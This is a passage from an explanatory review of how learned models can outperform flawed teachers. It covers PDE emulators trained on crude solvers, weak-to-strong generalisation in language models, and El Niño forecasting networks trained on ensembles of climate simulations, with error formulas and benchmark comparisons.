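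How impressive this is depends on the choice of teacher. With $\gamma_1 = -1$, the exact solution copies every value one cell along. The standard explicit solver, which uses only old values, does this, so running it instead of the teacher would have given no error. The emulator could also have matched the exact solution, with $\theta_0 = 0$ and $\theta_1 = 1$, but fitting it to the teacher's data led to different values. When Koehler and Thuerey compared their emulator with the explicit solver instead of its teacher, they found almost no gain at time steps for which the explicit solver is stable.

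### Diffusion and unfinished calculations

The diffusion equation describes heat spreading through a rod. Short waves should die away quickly, but the implicit solver damps them too little. The emulator again has the form of an explicit method, with diffusion strength as a free parameter. In an example from Köhler's thesis, the correct strength is 0.5, and fitting the emulator to the implicit solver at relative mode 0.15 gives about 0.41. A wave 4 cells long should keep 0.540 of its amplitude in one step. The solver keeps 0.667 and the emulator 0.585, so $\xi$ is about 0.36. As with advection, the emulator is more accurate than the solver on waves shorter than those it was trained on.

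For the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the electric potential around a set of charges, the emulator beats the solver on longer waves. The solver is iterative and stops before it converges. Ten iterations recover 97% of the final amplitude of a wave 8 grid cells long, but only 55% for a wave 16 cells long. An emulator trained on the shorter wave learns to recover 97% at every wavelength, so its error on the longer wave is only about 4% of the solver's. Whether an emulator gains on longer or shorter waves depends on where its solver is worst, and an emulator trained where its solver is accurate can do well by applying the same rule elsewhere.

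The extra accuracy comes from the emulator's design. The data contain nothing about the true solution that the solver didn't put there, but the emulator's designers chose a network structure that resembles a reasonable method for the equation. Machine-learning researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias, and it is a kind of grounding. A similar idea, expressed as an inequality, helps explain some results for language models trained on a weaker model's labels.

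### Neural networks on the advection problem

Real emulators have thousands or millions of parameters, so they can copy the faults of the solver that trained them much better. Koehler and Thuerey therefore repeated the advection test with networks of about 30,000 parameters. They trained the networks on 300 single steps of the longest wave on a ring of 100 points, then ran them for 50 steps.

When the test also used only the longest wave, nearly every type of network beat its teacher after some initial steps, whether the teacher was the implicit solver or the more accurate explicit one. The result with the explicit solver is more surprising, because the two-parameter emulator trained on that solver simply reproduces it and can't improve on it. Koehler and Thuerey conclude that the networks' errors accumulate more favourably over a rollout. They have a proof for the simple emulator but not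 for neural networks.

A harder test started from mixtures of the five longest waves, although the networks had trained on only one. According to the paper, only the plain convolutional network did about as well as the two-parameter emulator had. A convolutional network computes each new value from nearby points and uses the same rule everywhere. A rule for how material arrives from upstream still applies when the wave gets shorter. The solver's errors involve the whole ring because it solves for all points together, so a network that uses only nearby points has difficulty reproducing them. A Fourier neural operator splits the field into waves and learns separate multipliers for each, so what it learns from one wave carries over less to the others. A Transformer compares every point with every other and has no built-in measure of distance.

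The paper's follow-up experiments make this distinction look more like one of degree. The table shows $\xi$ after ten steps of the harder test.

| Network | Restriction | $\xi$ after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Receptive field 1 | 3.6 |
| Convolutional | Receptive field 4 | 0.73 |
| Convolutional | Receptive field 11, as in the main test | 0.82 |
| Fourier neural operator | 1 wave | 6.35 |
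| Fourier neural operator | 2 waves | 0.59 |
| Fourier neural operator | 12 waves, as in the main test | 0.88 |

The receptive field is how far along the ring the network can draw information from. Fourier operators also reached ratios below 1, and the best of them beat every convolutional network. All four networks that fell below 1 had a ratio of about 1.0 on the first step, so their advantage came from the rollout, whereas the two-parameter emulator gained its advantage from a better first step in unfamiliar conditions.

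The restrictions support Koehler and Thuerey's main explanation better than the contrast between designs does. A network with too little capacity can't represent the motion. One with slightly more learns the motion but not all of the solver's errors, and capacity beyond that tends to make it reproduce those errors more closely. The trend isn't perfectly regular, since a Fourier operator with eight waves did better than one with four.

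### A shock that moves at the right speed

The Burgers equation adds a difficulty that real fluids have. Fast-moving parts of the fluid catch up with slower parts ahead of them, and a smooth wave steepens into a shock, a nearly vertical jump. An implicit step uses the new velocities to calculate how the fluid moves, but those velocities are also the unknowns. A solver can start with an estimate of them, solve, put the result back in and repeat until the answer stops changing. Koehler and Thuerey's crude solver does this only once, using the old velocities as the estimate, so it moves the shock incorrectly. The accurate reference solver repeats the process until it converges.

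A UNet, a convolutional network that works at several resolutions, was trained on 500 examples of the crude solver's first step, while the wave was still smooth. In the rollout, it moved the later shock more accurately than the solver did. The ratio of its error to the solver's fell to about 0.86 on the third step, returned to 1 on the seventh and then rose above it. Other networks kept their advantage for longer, based on median results from 30 training runs.

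| Network | $\xi$ at step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet (convolutions with gaps, to see further) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| UNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

The Transformer was worse than its teacher from the second step on. Köhler's thesis says that gains during rollouts appeared in all the architectures tested, but that claim can't include this experiment.

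Koehler and Thuerey suggest that the UNet learned a corrected version of the unfinished calculation from smooth states and could apply it to sharp ones. The choice of training data probably helped too. The crude solver's error is much larger when the shock forms than in the first frames. By keeping only the early frames, the researchers selected the solver's most accurate output, which required knowing when the solver was reliable.

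### How bad the teacher has to be

In the same experiment, the gain disappeared quickly as the training solver improved. When the solver repeated its calculation twice per step instead of once, the UNet's best ratio was 0.97. With three repetitions the UNet never beat the solver, and with four its error was 1.84 times the solver's by the eighth step.

Köhler gives a likely reason for this limit. Emulators in the thesis's experiments typically have errors of around 1% of the size of the solution, and about 0.1% in the best cases, while a good solver can be made far more accurate than that. A network trained on an accurate solver adds its own approximation errors and has little solver error to correct. An emulator can beat its solver only if the solver's errors are larger than the emulator's approximation errors.

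The solver's errors must also be systematic and of a kind that the network's structure makes it less likely to reproduce. Köhler describes this as a mismatch between the emulator's biases and the solver's errors. Gains on new states also require test conditions that differ from the training conditions.

These results come from one-dimensional problems on regular grids with periodic boundaries, and nobody has shown a comparable effect in a full weather or climate model. ACE2-SHiELD inherited nearly all of its simulator's error. The simulator was not obviously too accurate to improve on, so a more likely explanation is that the network was large enough to learn the simulator's errors and nothing in its design favoured the real climate over the simulated one.

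Köhler nevertheless sees a practical use. If emulators can't benefit from a solver's accuracy beyond about 1%, and can correct some of its errors themselves, then developers waste computing time by producing every training example at full accuracy. Köhler proposes mixing output from faster, less accurate solvers with output from slower, more accurate ones, and telling the network which solver produced each example. Finding the best mixture is still an open problem.

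### Networks that learned the solver's errors

*What You See is Not What You Get* (Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller, 2024), an earlier study, reached a much less favourable result. It examined hybrid models, in which a neural network supplies one unknown term of an equation and conventional code computes the rest. Many researchers expect such hybrids to be more trustworthy than a network alone, because the equation already contains most of the physics.

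Simulators estimate derivatives from the differences between values at neighbouring grid points. Every such formula introduces a truncation error, which depends on the formula, the grid spacing and the shape of the solution. Training data from a simulation contain these errors mixed in with the physics, and a network that fits the data cannot separate the two.

Mohan and colleagues tested this on the Burgers equation. The network had to learn the diffusion term, while ordinary code handled advection, the movement of the fluid by its own velocity. The simulation that generated the training data used a first-order formula for advection. They compared two hybrids of network and code, one using the same formula and the other using a sixth-order formula, which is more accurate on smooth solutions. Everything else was the same, including the single training run, which began with a maximum velocity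 of 2.

The hybrid with the better formula performed worse. It produced unphysical oscillations even on the training run and broke down on some of the tests with higher starting velocities, which went up to 15. The hybrid with the matching formula stayed stable and fairly accurate, although its errors also grew as the tests moved further from the training conditions.

A first-order formula of this kind smears out sharp features much as real diffusion does. In the matching hybrid, the conventional code supplied the same smearing as the original simulation, so the network didn't have to. In the other hybrid, the network had to produce both the real and the artificial diffusion. The artificial diffusion depends on the velocity, so what the network learned at one velocity was wrong at others. On this account, the matching hybrid did well partly because its errors cancelled those in the data.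 Mohan and colleagues warn against taking such success as evidence that a network has learned the physics.

They found the same pattern in a version of the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes interacting water waves. There the network learned the advection term, and the hybrids differed in how they computed dispersion, the tendency of waves of different lengths to separate. Again the more accurate formula gave larger errors and stronger oscillations. The researchers checked that all the combinations of formulas were stable without the network.

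The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, because the emulator in the two-parameter example also learned its solver's error exactly at the training wavelength. The outcome depends on how that learned error carries over to other conditions. For the four-cell wave it became smaller than the solver's own error, while in the hybrids it became larger and sometimes made the model unstable. The hybrids also had to combine the network's output with code whose errors differed from those in the data, a problem that a full emulator doesn't have. Neither paper offers a general way to predict the outcome from the training data alone. As an early warning, Mohan and colleagues propose calculating from the trained model how fast a small disturbance would grow. The unstable Burgers hybrid showed excessive growth even in its training conditions.

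### When the answer key is wrong

The "true" solutions in Mohan and colleagues' tests came from the same kind of simulation as the training data, with the same kind of truncation errors. Part of the measured gap between the two hybrids may therefore reflect how well each reproduced those errors. Scoring against these solutions can't explain the oscillations and breakdowns, but it could make a milder difference between two models look like a difference in accuracy when it isn't.

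Koehler and Thuerey warn about this, and the four-cell wave shows how serious the problem can be. If a benchmark used the implicit solver as its reference, the "correct" amplitude after one step would be 0.447. A perfect copy of the solver would have no error, and the emulator, at 0.534, would have an error of 0.087. A model that gave the true amplitude of 1 would rank last, with an error of 0.553.

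Published benchmarks can have this problem without any sign of it. Köhler cites PDEBench, a widely used collection of simulation data, which provides fixed datasets without a solver that users can adjust. Researchers therefore cannot easily tell whether an emulator has solved the equation or reproduced the errors of the program that made the data. Köhler recommends in the thesis that benchmarks include the data generator, so that users can train at one level of accuracy and test at a higher one. On their project page, Koehler and Thuerey also suggest using experimental measurements as the reference where available.

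Köhler also notes that $\xi$ depends on the choice of solver in its denominator. The thesis cites a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim, which found that many papers on machine learning for such equations compare their models' speed with that of weak or badly tuned solvers, and that the reported advantage often shrinks against a good one. The same caution applies to accuracy, because beating the solver that made the training data is a weaker result than beating the best solver available for the same computing time.

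Researchers who have an accurate solver to test an emulator against may still lack the compute to train the emulator on that solver's output. Testing may take only a few accurate runs, while training may take thousands, and a crude solver may be the only one they can run that often.

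## Strong language models trained on a weaker model's labels

Developers of language models may also have to work with a teacher they know to be flawed. They train chatbots partly on people's judgements of the answers, but people could not reliably judge a million lines of complicated code from a model more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a stand-in for this problem by training a language model on labels from a much smaller one. The student usually became more accurate than its teacher, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation.

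### The original experiments

Both models had already been through pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. For each task, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on correct answers. They had it label new examples, then fine-tuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct answers, and treated its score as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the teacher and the ceiling:

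$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 50%.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the chess task, the model had to find the best move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer.

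| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With larger students | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some pairs close in size | Falls | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
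| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low | Further training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The confidence term, added to the training objective, rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. No single change helped on all three tasks. Results were worst on reward modelling, although it is the task closest to the original problem, since developers use reward models to train chatbots.

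The basic effect also appears in open models. EleutherAI, a research organisation, found it across 21 language datasets, using a student with 8 billion parameters and a teacher with half a billion. Most of the changes it tried making to the training did not help, though the confidence term may have.

### Errors that the student cannot represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student must improve on a teacher it imitates. Let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between the predictions of $f$ and $g$. Write $f^*$ for the truth, $w$ for the teacher and $s$ for the student. The student can represent some set of functions, and training picks the one closest to the teacher. If the set contains the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members,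 then

$$d(s, f^*) \le d(w, f^*) - d(s, w).$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them.

In a simple example in the plane, with squared distance in place of $d$, the truth is at (0,0), the teacher is at (3,4), and the student can represent only points on the horizontal axis. The closest of these to the teacher is (3,0). The teacher's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, the disagreement is 16, and the student's squared error is 9. The student keeps all of the horizontal part of the teacher's error and loses the vertical part, which it can't represent.

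Here the two sides of the inequality are equal, by Pythagoras' theorem. In general, because the set is convex, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the set and come closer to the teacher, so the student would not be the member of the set closest to the teacher.

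The guarantee can fail if the truth lies outside the set of functions the student can represent. If the truth moves to (0,4) and everything else stays in place, the teacher's squared error is 9, but the student still lands at (3,0), where its squared error is 25. With the truth at (0,2), both errors are 13. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the general rule for students restricted to a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The student's gain over the teacher is the squared size of the part of the teacher's error that the student can't represent, minus the squared distance from the truth to the nearest function the student can represent. The gain is 16 − 0 = 16 in the first example and 0 − 16 = −16 with the truth at (0,4).

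It can also fail if the set is not convex. Suppose the student can represent only the points (0,0), which is the truth, and (6,4). The student chooses (6,4) because it is closer to the teacher, which gives a squared error of 52. A student that can represent the whole plane satisfies the conditions but does no better than the teacher, because it copies the teacher exactly.

A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate its student will be. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teacher has the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the teacher's larger errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

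The conditions are realistic when developers freeze a pretrained network and train only a final linear layer, because linear functions form a convex set. Charikar and colleagues tested this case by predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility, and found that the student's gain was close to its disagreement with the teacher. When they swapped the models' roles in simulations, giving the student the worse representation, the disagreement measured its loss instead. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification. But Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, which can represent many more functions. Those functions do not form a convex set, so the inequality may explain their results but does not guarantee them.

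### Pretraining as earlier grounding

Designers gave the two-parameter emulator of a moving wave the form of a reasonable numerical method, which usefully restricted what it could learn. A large language model has no such simple structure, and which functions it learns more easily depends mostly on its pretraining.

A fresh emulator starts from random weights, so nearly everything it learns about the atmosphere comes from its teacher's data. A strong language model has already learned a great deal from text by people who were often more knowledgeable than its small teacher, so the weak labels mainly indicate which task to perform. This earlier knowledge counts as grounding under the definition used for emulators, because it reached the student by a route other than the teacher. This comparison between language models and emulators is an inference. A closer weather counterpart to the strong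 language model would be an emulator trained first on ERA5 and then on output from SHiELD.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much pretraining matters. They took 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained a final layer for each on a smaller model's judgements of which answers were more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat the teacher. Later versions did, by a margin that grew and then levelled off. The best versions tended to be those whose internal activations already separated good answers from bad ones most clearly.

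*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the student's and the teacher's contributions separately. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the large students averaged 75.1% before training, and their smaller, fine-tuned teachers scored 4.1 points higher. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students' scores by 7.4 points, while training on correct answers raised them by 11.2. These averages give a PGR of about 46%. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which it could not have learned by copying that teacher. On questions that only the teacher got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Some of those answers probably came from the teacher, though chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

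*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses labels generated by the pretrained model itself instead of an outside teacher's. The method did no better than guessing on an invented task in which poems counted as better if they mentioned the sun. Pretraining had given the model some notion of a good poem, but without outside labels it had no way to learn this preference.

However, a student can beat its teacher without pretraining. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student with a stronger penalty on complicated functions can correct a teacher whose penalty was too weak. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied simple networks of different widths with random, untrained features. In the best case, the student's error was proportional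 to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduced the student's a hundredfold. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that pretraining is the central mechanism in large language models.

### Recovering more of the gap

Newer methods have recovered much more of the gap, often by using some correct answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label was correct, and kept only the labels it rated highest. They trained the network on questions with known answers from a different benchmark. On multiple-choice questions, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters scored 52.6%. A student with 14 billion already scored 79.4% before training on the teacher's labels, so beating the teacher meant little. The student scored 86.0% after training on randomly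 chosen teacher labels, 87.1% on filtered labels and 87.0% on correct answers.

On chess puzzles, training on the same teacher's filtered moves even worked better than training on the official solutions. The teacher solved 6.9% of the puzzles, and a 14-billion-parameter student trained on its filtered moves solved 44.1%, compared with 40.0% for a student trained on the same number of official solutions. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles, since a student trained on the official solutions to the filtered puzzles solved 43.6%. A chain of successively larger models reached 48.2%.

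In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct answers influenced which methods they chose. The researchers then tried two of the methods on other tasks. Both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on code, where the student's predictions before fine-tuning were much weaker. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, another of the agents' best methods gained half a point, which was within the noise.

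### Copying the teacher's mistakes

The main objection to weak-to-strong training is that a capable student may learn to predict its teacher's labels, including the mistakes, because the training objective rewards doing so. Burns and colleagues expect that plain fine-tuning on unlimited data would produce a perfect imitation of the teacher and a PGR of zero.

They found signs of this in their experiments. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct answers. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share the teacher's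 mistake on at least 10% of questions. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, well-initialised students overtook their teachers but, with prolonged training, slowly drifted back towards the teachers' level of error.

One reply is that the teacher's mistakes may be harder to learn than the task. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. The confidence term reduced copying further. According to *Allspark* (2026), some newer methods transfer only the change that fine-tuning made in the teacher, rather than all of its behaviour. Mistakes that the teacher made both before and after fine-tuning should then partly cancel out.

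This reply is weaker when the mistakes are systematic and easy to learn. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods meant for tasks that people can't supervise well. All of them performed worse when the data contained a feature more prominent to the model than the truth, and the paper warns that earlier evaluations on idealised datasets may have been too optimistic. Goel and colleagues report that students gained more when their errors differed from the teacher's, but that among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

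Human teachers may be worse in this respect than small models. Pretraining on human text gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their experiments may understate the problem, because their students had no comparable practice at imitating small language models. In the example of the plane, common human misconceptions would lie along the axis, so the student would keep them.

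Burns and colleagues also note that the pretraining text probably contained material much like their test questions. A student could draw on answers that competent people had already written, but no such answers would exist for a model working beyond human ability. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a newer network that had been pretrained on images without labels. The student still became much more accurate than AlexNet, because its pretraining images had given it information about the visual world that did not come from AlexNet.

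## El Niño forecasts and chess: students of many imperfect teachers

A student with a single teacher can copy every mistake the teacher makes consistently. When many teachers make different mistakes about the same thing, a student that fits all of their data tends to learn what they agree on. It can outperform each of them without a better design or any earlier knowledge of the subject. El Niño forecasters and researchers who train models to imitate human chess players have both tested the extent of this effect.

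El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and shifts rainfall and temperature around the world. Its cold counterpart is La Niña, and climate scientists call the whole cycle the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, or ENSO. They track it with the Niño 3.4 index, which measures how much warmer or cooler than normal the sea surface is in a central stretch of the equatorial Pacific.

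### A network trained on 21 climate models

Ham, Kim and Luo (2019), in *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts*, trained convolutional networks to forecast this index up to 23 months ahead, with a separate network for each target season. The inputs were three months of maps of sea surface temperature and the average temperature of the upper 300 metres. Global records of ocean temperature begin in 1871 and provide only one example of each season per year, so each network had fewer than 150 real examples from which to set more than 117,000 parameters.

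To get more examples, Ham and colleagues used CMIP5, a collection of simulations run under common rules by climate research centres around the world. One run from each of 21 climate models gave 2,961 examples per calendar month. The models received the historical rise in greenhouse gases but no ocean measurements, so their El Niños came in different years from the real ones. Ham and colleagues trained the network on these simulations for 700 passes, then on a reanalysis of the real ocean from 1871 to 1973 for 20 passes. They tested it on the years 1984 to 2017, leaving the ten years in between unused because the ocean changes slowly enough to carry information from one period into the next.

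They scored forecasts by their correlation with the observed index. A correlation of 1 means that forecast and index rise and fall together perfectly, and forecasters usually treat anything above 0.5 as useful. The network stayed above 0.5 up to 17 months ahead. SINTEX-F, a leading dynamical system (a simulator that starts from the observed state of the ocean), scored 0.37 at 17 months. At leads longer than six months, the network beat every dynamical system in the comparison. Its advantage was clearest in forecasts for late spring to autumn. For May to July, the network's forecasts were useful up to 11 months ahead, compared with four months for SINTEX-F.

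The test record is short, though. In winter forecasts made 18 months ahead, the network's correlation was 0.64 and SINTEX-F's was 0.49. A correlation of about 0.5 from 34 independent winters has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so luck could account for a good part of that gap. The paper's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, because Ham and colleagues resampled the members of each ensemble but kept the years fixed.

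### Predicting the type of El Niño without real training data

Some El Niños warm the eastern Pacific most and others the central Pacific, with different effects on weather elsewhere. Ham and colleagues built a second network to predict whether an El Niño would be eastern, central or mixed. They trained it only on simulations, which contained 872 El Niños, because the El Niños before 1974 in the reanalysis were all of one type.

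Twelve months ahead, the network predicted the correct type of El Niño 66.7% of the time. Random guesses scored between 12.5% and 62.5% in 95% of trials, and Ham and colleagues calculated a 0.016 probability of doing as well as the network by chance. None of the dynamical systems did significantly better than random guessing. So a network trained only on simulator output appeared to predict El Niño type when simulators of the same general kind could not do so reliably.

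This suggests that a student can sometimes learn without real training examples, if its teachers' output contains the right relationships between early signs and later events. But the work still drew on observations, since each test forecast started from maps of the real ocean, and climate modellers had spent decades comparing their simulators with measurements.

The test was also very small, with only 34 winters. El Niños occurred in about 29% of the simulated winters, and at that rate the test would include about ten. If it included fewer than 24, one more wrong answer would have lowered the score to the range of random guessing. The result shows that training on simulations alone is worth trying, but it can't show how reliable the method is.

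### What averaging removes

Suppose several teachers forecast a temperature. Each teacher's error is the sum of a systematic part $b$, which they all share, and an independent part that averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean squared error of the average of $n$ teachers is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, one teacher has a mean squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging 20 teachers reduces the error to 1 + 4/20 = 1.2, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 1.004, but adding more teachers never brings it below 1.

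A student can learn this average without anyone computing it, because training on squared error, as Ham and colleagues did, favours average outcomes. The 21 simulations never show the same month of the same ocean, so the network averages the models' versions of how one ocean state leads to another. Twenty-one runs of a single climate model would have helped less, because every run would contain that model's systematic errors, just as the training data for ACE2-SHiELD contained SHiELD's.

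Climate models are not fully independent either, since their developers often borrow code and make the same simplifications. If the varying parts of any two teachers' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, the average of 20 teachers has a mean squared error of 2.15 instead of 1.2. Adding a twenty-first teacher of the same kind would hardly reduce that error, while adding one whose errors are unrelated to the others' would help more.

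Nothing in the teachers' answers distinguishes a mistake they all make from the truth. Averaging the answers will not remove such a mistake, though a student may avoid it if the student's structure can't represent it, as in the projection inequality for language models. Outside evidence can remove it quickly. Suppose forecasters know the true outcomes of 20 past cases. Comparing these with the average of the 20 teachers gives an estimate of the shared error with a typical error of 0.1. Subtracting the estimate lowers the mean squared error from 1.2 to about 0.21.

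Estimating one correction takes far less data than learning the whole task. This may be why Ham and colleagues found a century of reanalysis useful after training on simulations, although it was too little to train on alone. They say this second round of training corrected systematic errors the network had learned from the climate models. Martin and colleagues later used the same order for weather forecasting, fine-tuning on ERA5 after training on AI-generated data.

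A constant error like the one in this example does not affect a correlation. ENSO forecasters also subtract each system's long-term average before scoring it. The shared errors that lower the systems' scores are in how they simulate the ocean's behavior, such as El Niños that grow too slowly or in the wrong place.

### The average of the simulators catches up

Ham and colleagues trained their network on simulations from 21 climate models but compared it mostly with individual dynamical systems. Chen, Jin and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Combined dynamical-deep learning ENSO forecasts* (2025). They retrained Ham's 2019 design and a newer transformer, 3D-Geoformer, on simulations from 31 models in CMIP6, the successor to CMIP5. They compared both networks with eight dynamical models from a North American forecasting project for 1982 to 2018.

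The networks beat six of the eight dynamical models, but the average forecast of all eight was about as good as the networks'. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation close to the example of the 20 teachers. Models with larger errors in the average temperature of the tropical Pacific tended to forecast worse, and the average of the models had the smallest such error. Both the networks and the average draw on many simulators rather than one, so much of the networks' advantage in the 2019 comparison may have come from the number of teachers. But the dynamical forecasts in this test end after a year, so it doesn't settle whether networks are better at forecasting 17 months ahead.

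Chen and colleagues then averaged the two networks' forecasts with the dynamical average. Across 132 combinations of starting month and lead time, the combined forecast was significantly better than the dynamical average alone in 67, the convolutional network in 68 and 3D-Geoformer in 47. The networks and the simulators must therefore make partly different mistakes, even though the networks learned from simulators.

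They also used the networks to choose among the many forecasts that a dynamical model produces from slightly different starting states, keeping the half closest to a network's prediction for the winter. This improved the forecasts from five of the eight models. For one model, it raised the correlation about nine months ahead from 0.67 to 0.77.

The networks consistently underestimated the strongest events, probably because they were trained on few extreme examples, with a method that favours smooth output. GraphCast's forecasts have a similar problem. Correlation doesn't measure this error, since a forecast that is always half as strong as the real event can still have a correlation of 1.

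Operational forecasters rely on the same principle. Columbia University's International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) publishes a widely used seasonal outlook. According to IRI's *ENSO Forecast* (2026), the outlook for June 2026 gave equal weight to 24 models, 15 dynamical and nine statistical.

### Are the simulations necessary?

Later studies differ on how much real and simulated data each contribute. Chen and colleagues found that their networks' skill came mainly from the simulations and that adding observations helped little. They did not train 3D-Geoformer further on reanalysis, because its developers had found that this made its forecasts worse.

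*Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result. Xu and colleagues trained one version of a diffusion model, a network that produces forecasts by gradually removing noise, only on an observation-based record of sea surface temperature from 1940 to 1999. Its correlation on the years 2000 to 2023 stayed above 0.5 for 14 months, compared with seven months for a version first trained on CMIP6 simulations. They attribute the difference to systematic errors in the simulations, which the network had to unlearn.

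Several other researchers share this concern. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) points out that an earlier transformer predicted the Niño 3.4 index well up to 18 months ahead but did worse elsewhere in the Pacific because of errors in its simulated training data. The paper's own method uses only satellite-era observations and reanalysis to predict, up to two years ahead, whether the Pacific will be in El Niño, La Niña or neither. In *Achieving explainable ENSO prediction using small data training*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2026) combined a network with a dynamical model so that the network could be trained on a small set of observations.

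Another alternative to simulated data is a model with so few parameters that the real record is long enough to fit it. In *Explainable El Niño predictability from climate mode interactions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2024) wrote simple equations for the exchange of heat between the surface and deeper water in the equatorial Pacific, and linked them to eight recurring temperature patterns in other ocean regions. They called the model XRO. When fitted to observations from 1950–1999 and tested on 2002–2022, it forecast El Niño better than the average of IRI's dynamical models at lead times beyond nine months, and about as well as the best AI model. Its forecasts got worse when the researchers set the starting values for the other regions to normal, so they could trace part of its skill to those regions.

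Zhao and colleagues also fitted XRO to climate model output and used it to forecast the real ocean. Its forecasts were better when the climate model had smaller errors in its ENSO behaviour and in the links between ocean regions, so XRO's equations didn't stop it from learning the climate model's systematic errors.

| Forecaster | Training data | Test years | Months with correlation above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
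| Convolutional network (2019) | 21 climate models, then reanalysis | 1984–2017 | 17 |
| Same design and 3D-Geoformer, retrained (2025) | 31 climate models | 1982–2018 | 16–18 |
| Diffusion model (2025) | Climate models first | 1980–2021 | 26 |
| Diffusion model (2025) | Climate models first | 2000–2023 | 7 |
| Diffusion model (2025) | Observation-based record only | 2000–2023 | 14 |
| XRO (2024) | Observations, leaving out the years under test | 1979–2022 | 17 |

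A model's score can depend heavily on the test years. The diffusion model that trained first on simulations has two results, 26 months and seven. ENSO is harder to forecast after 2000, which Xu and colleagues connect with a change in its behaviour. Ranking the models by the last column would therefore mean little.

The newest results don't favour one kind of training data. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) reported useful forecasts up to 20 months ahead from CTEFNet, a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) describes a version trained on simulations from 18 CMIP6 models. Seoul National University still issues monthly forecasts from the 2019 network, according to its *ENSO Forecast Using the Deep Learning*. *Tracing Uncertainties of Extreme El Niño Prediction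 to Mesoscale Ocean Currents* (November 2026) reported that a learned ocean model kept its correlation above 0.5 for 81 five-day periods, or about 13 months.

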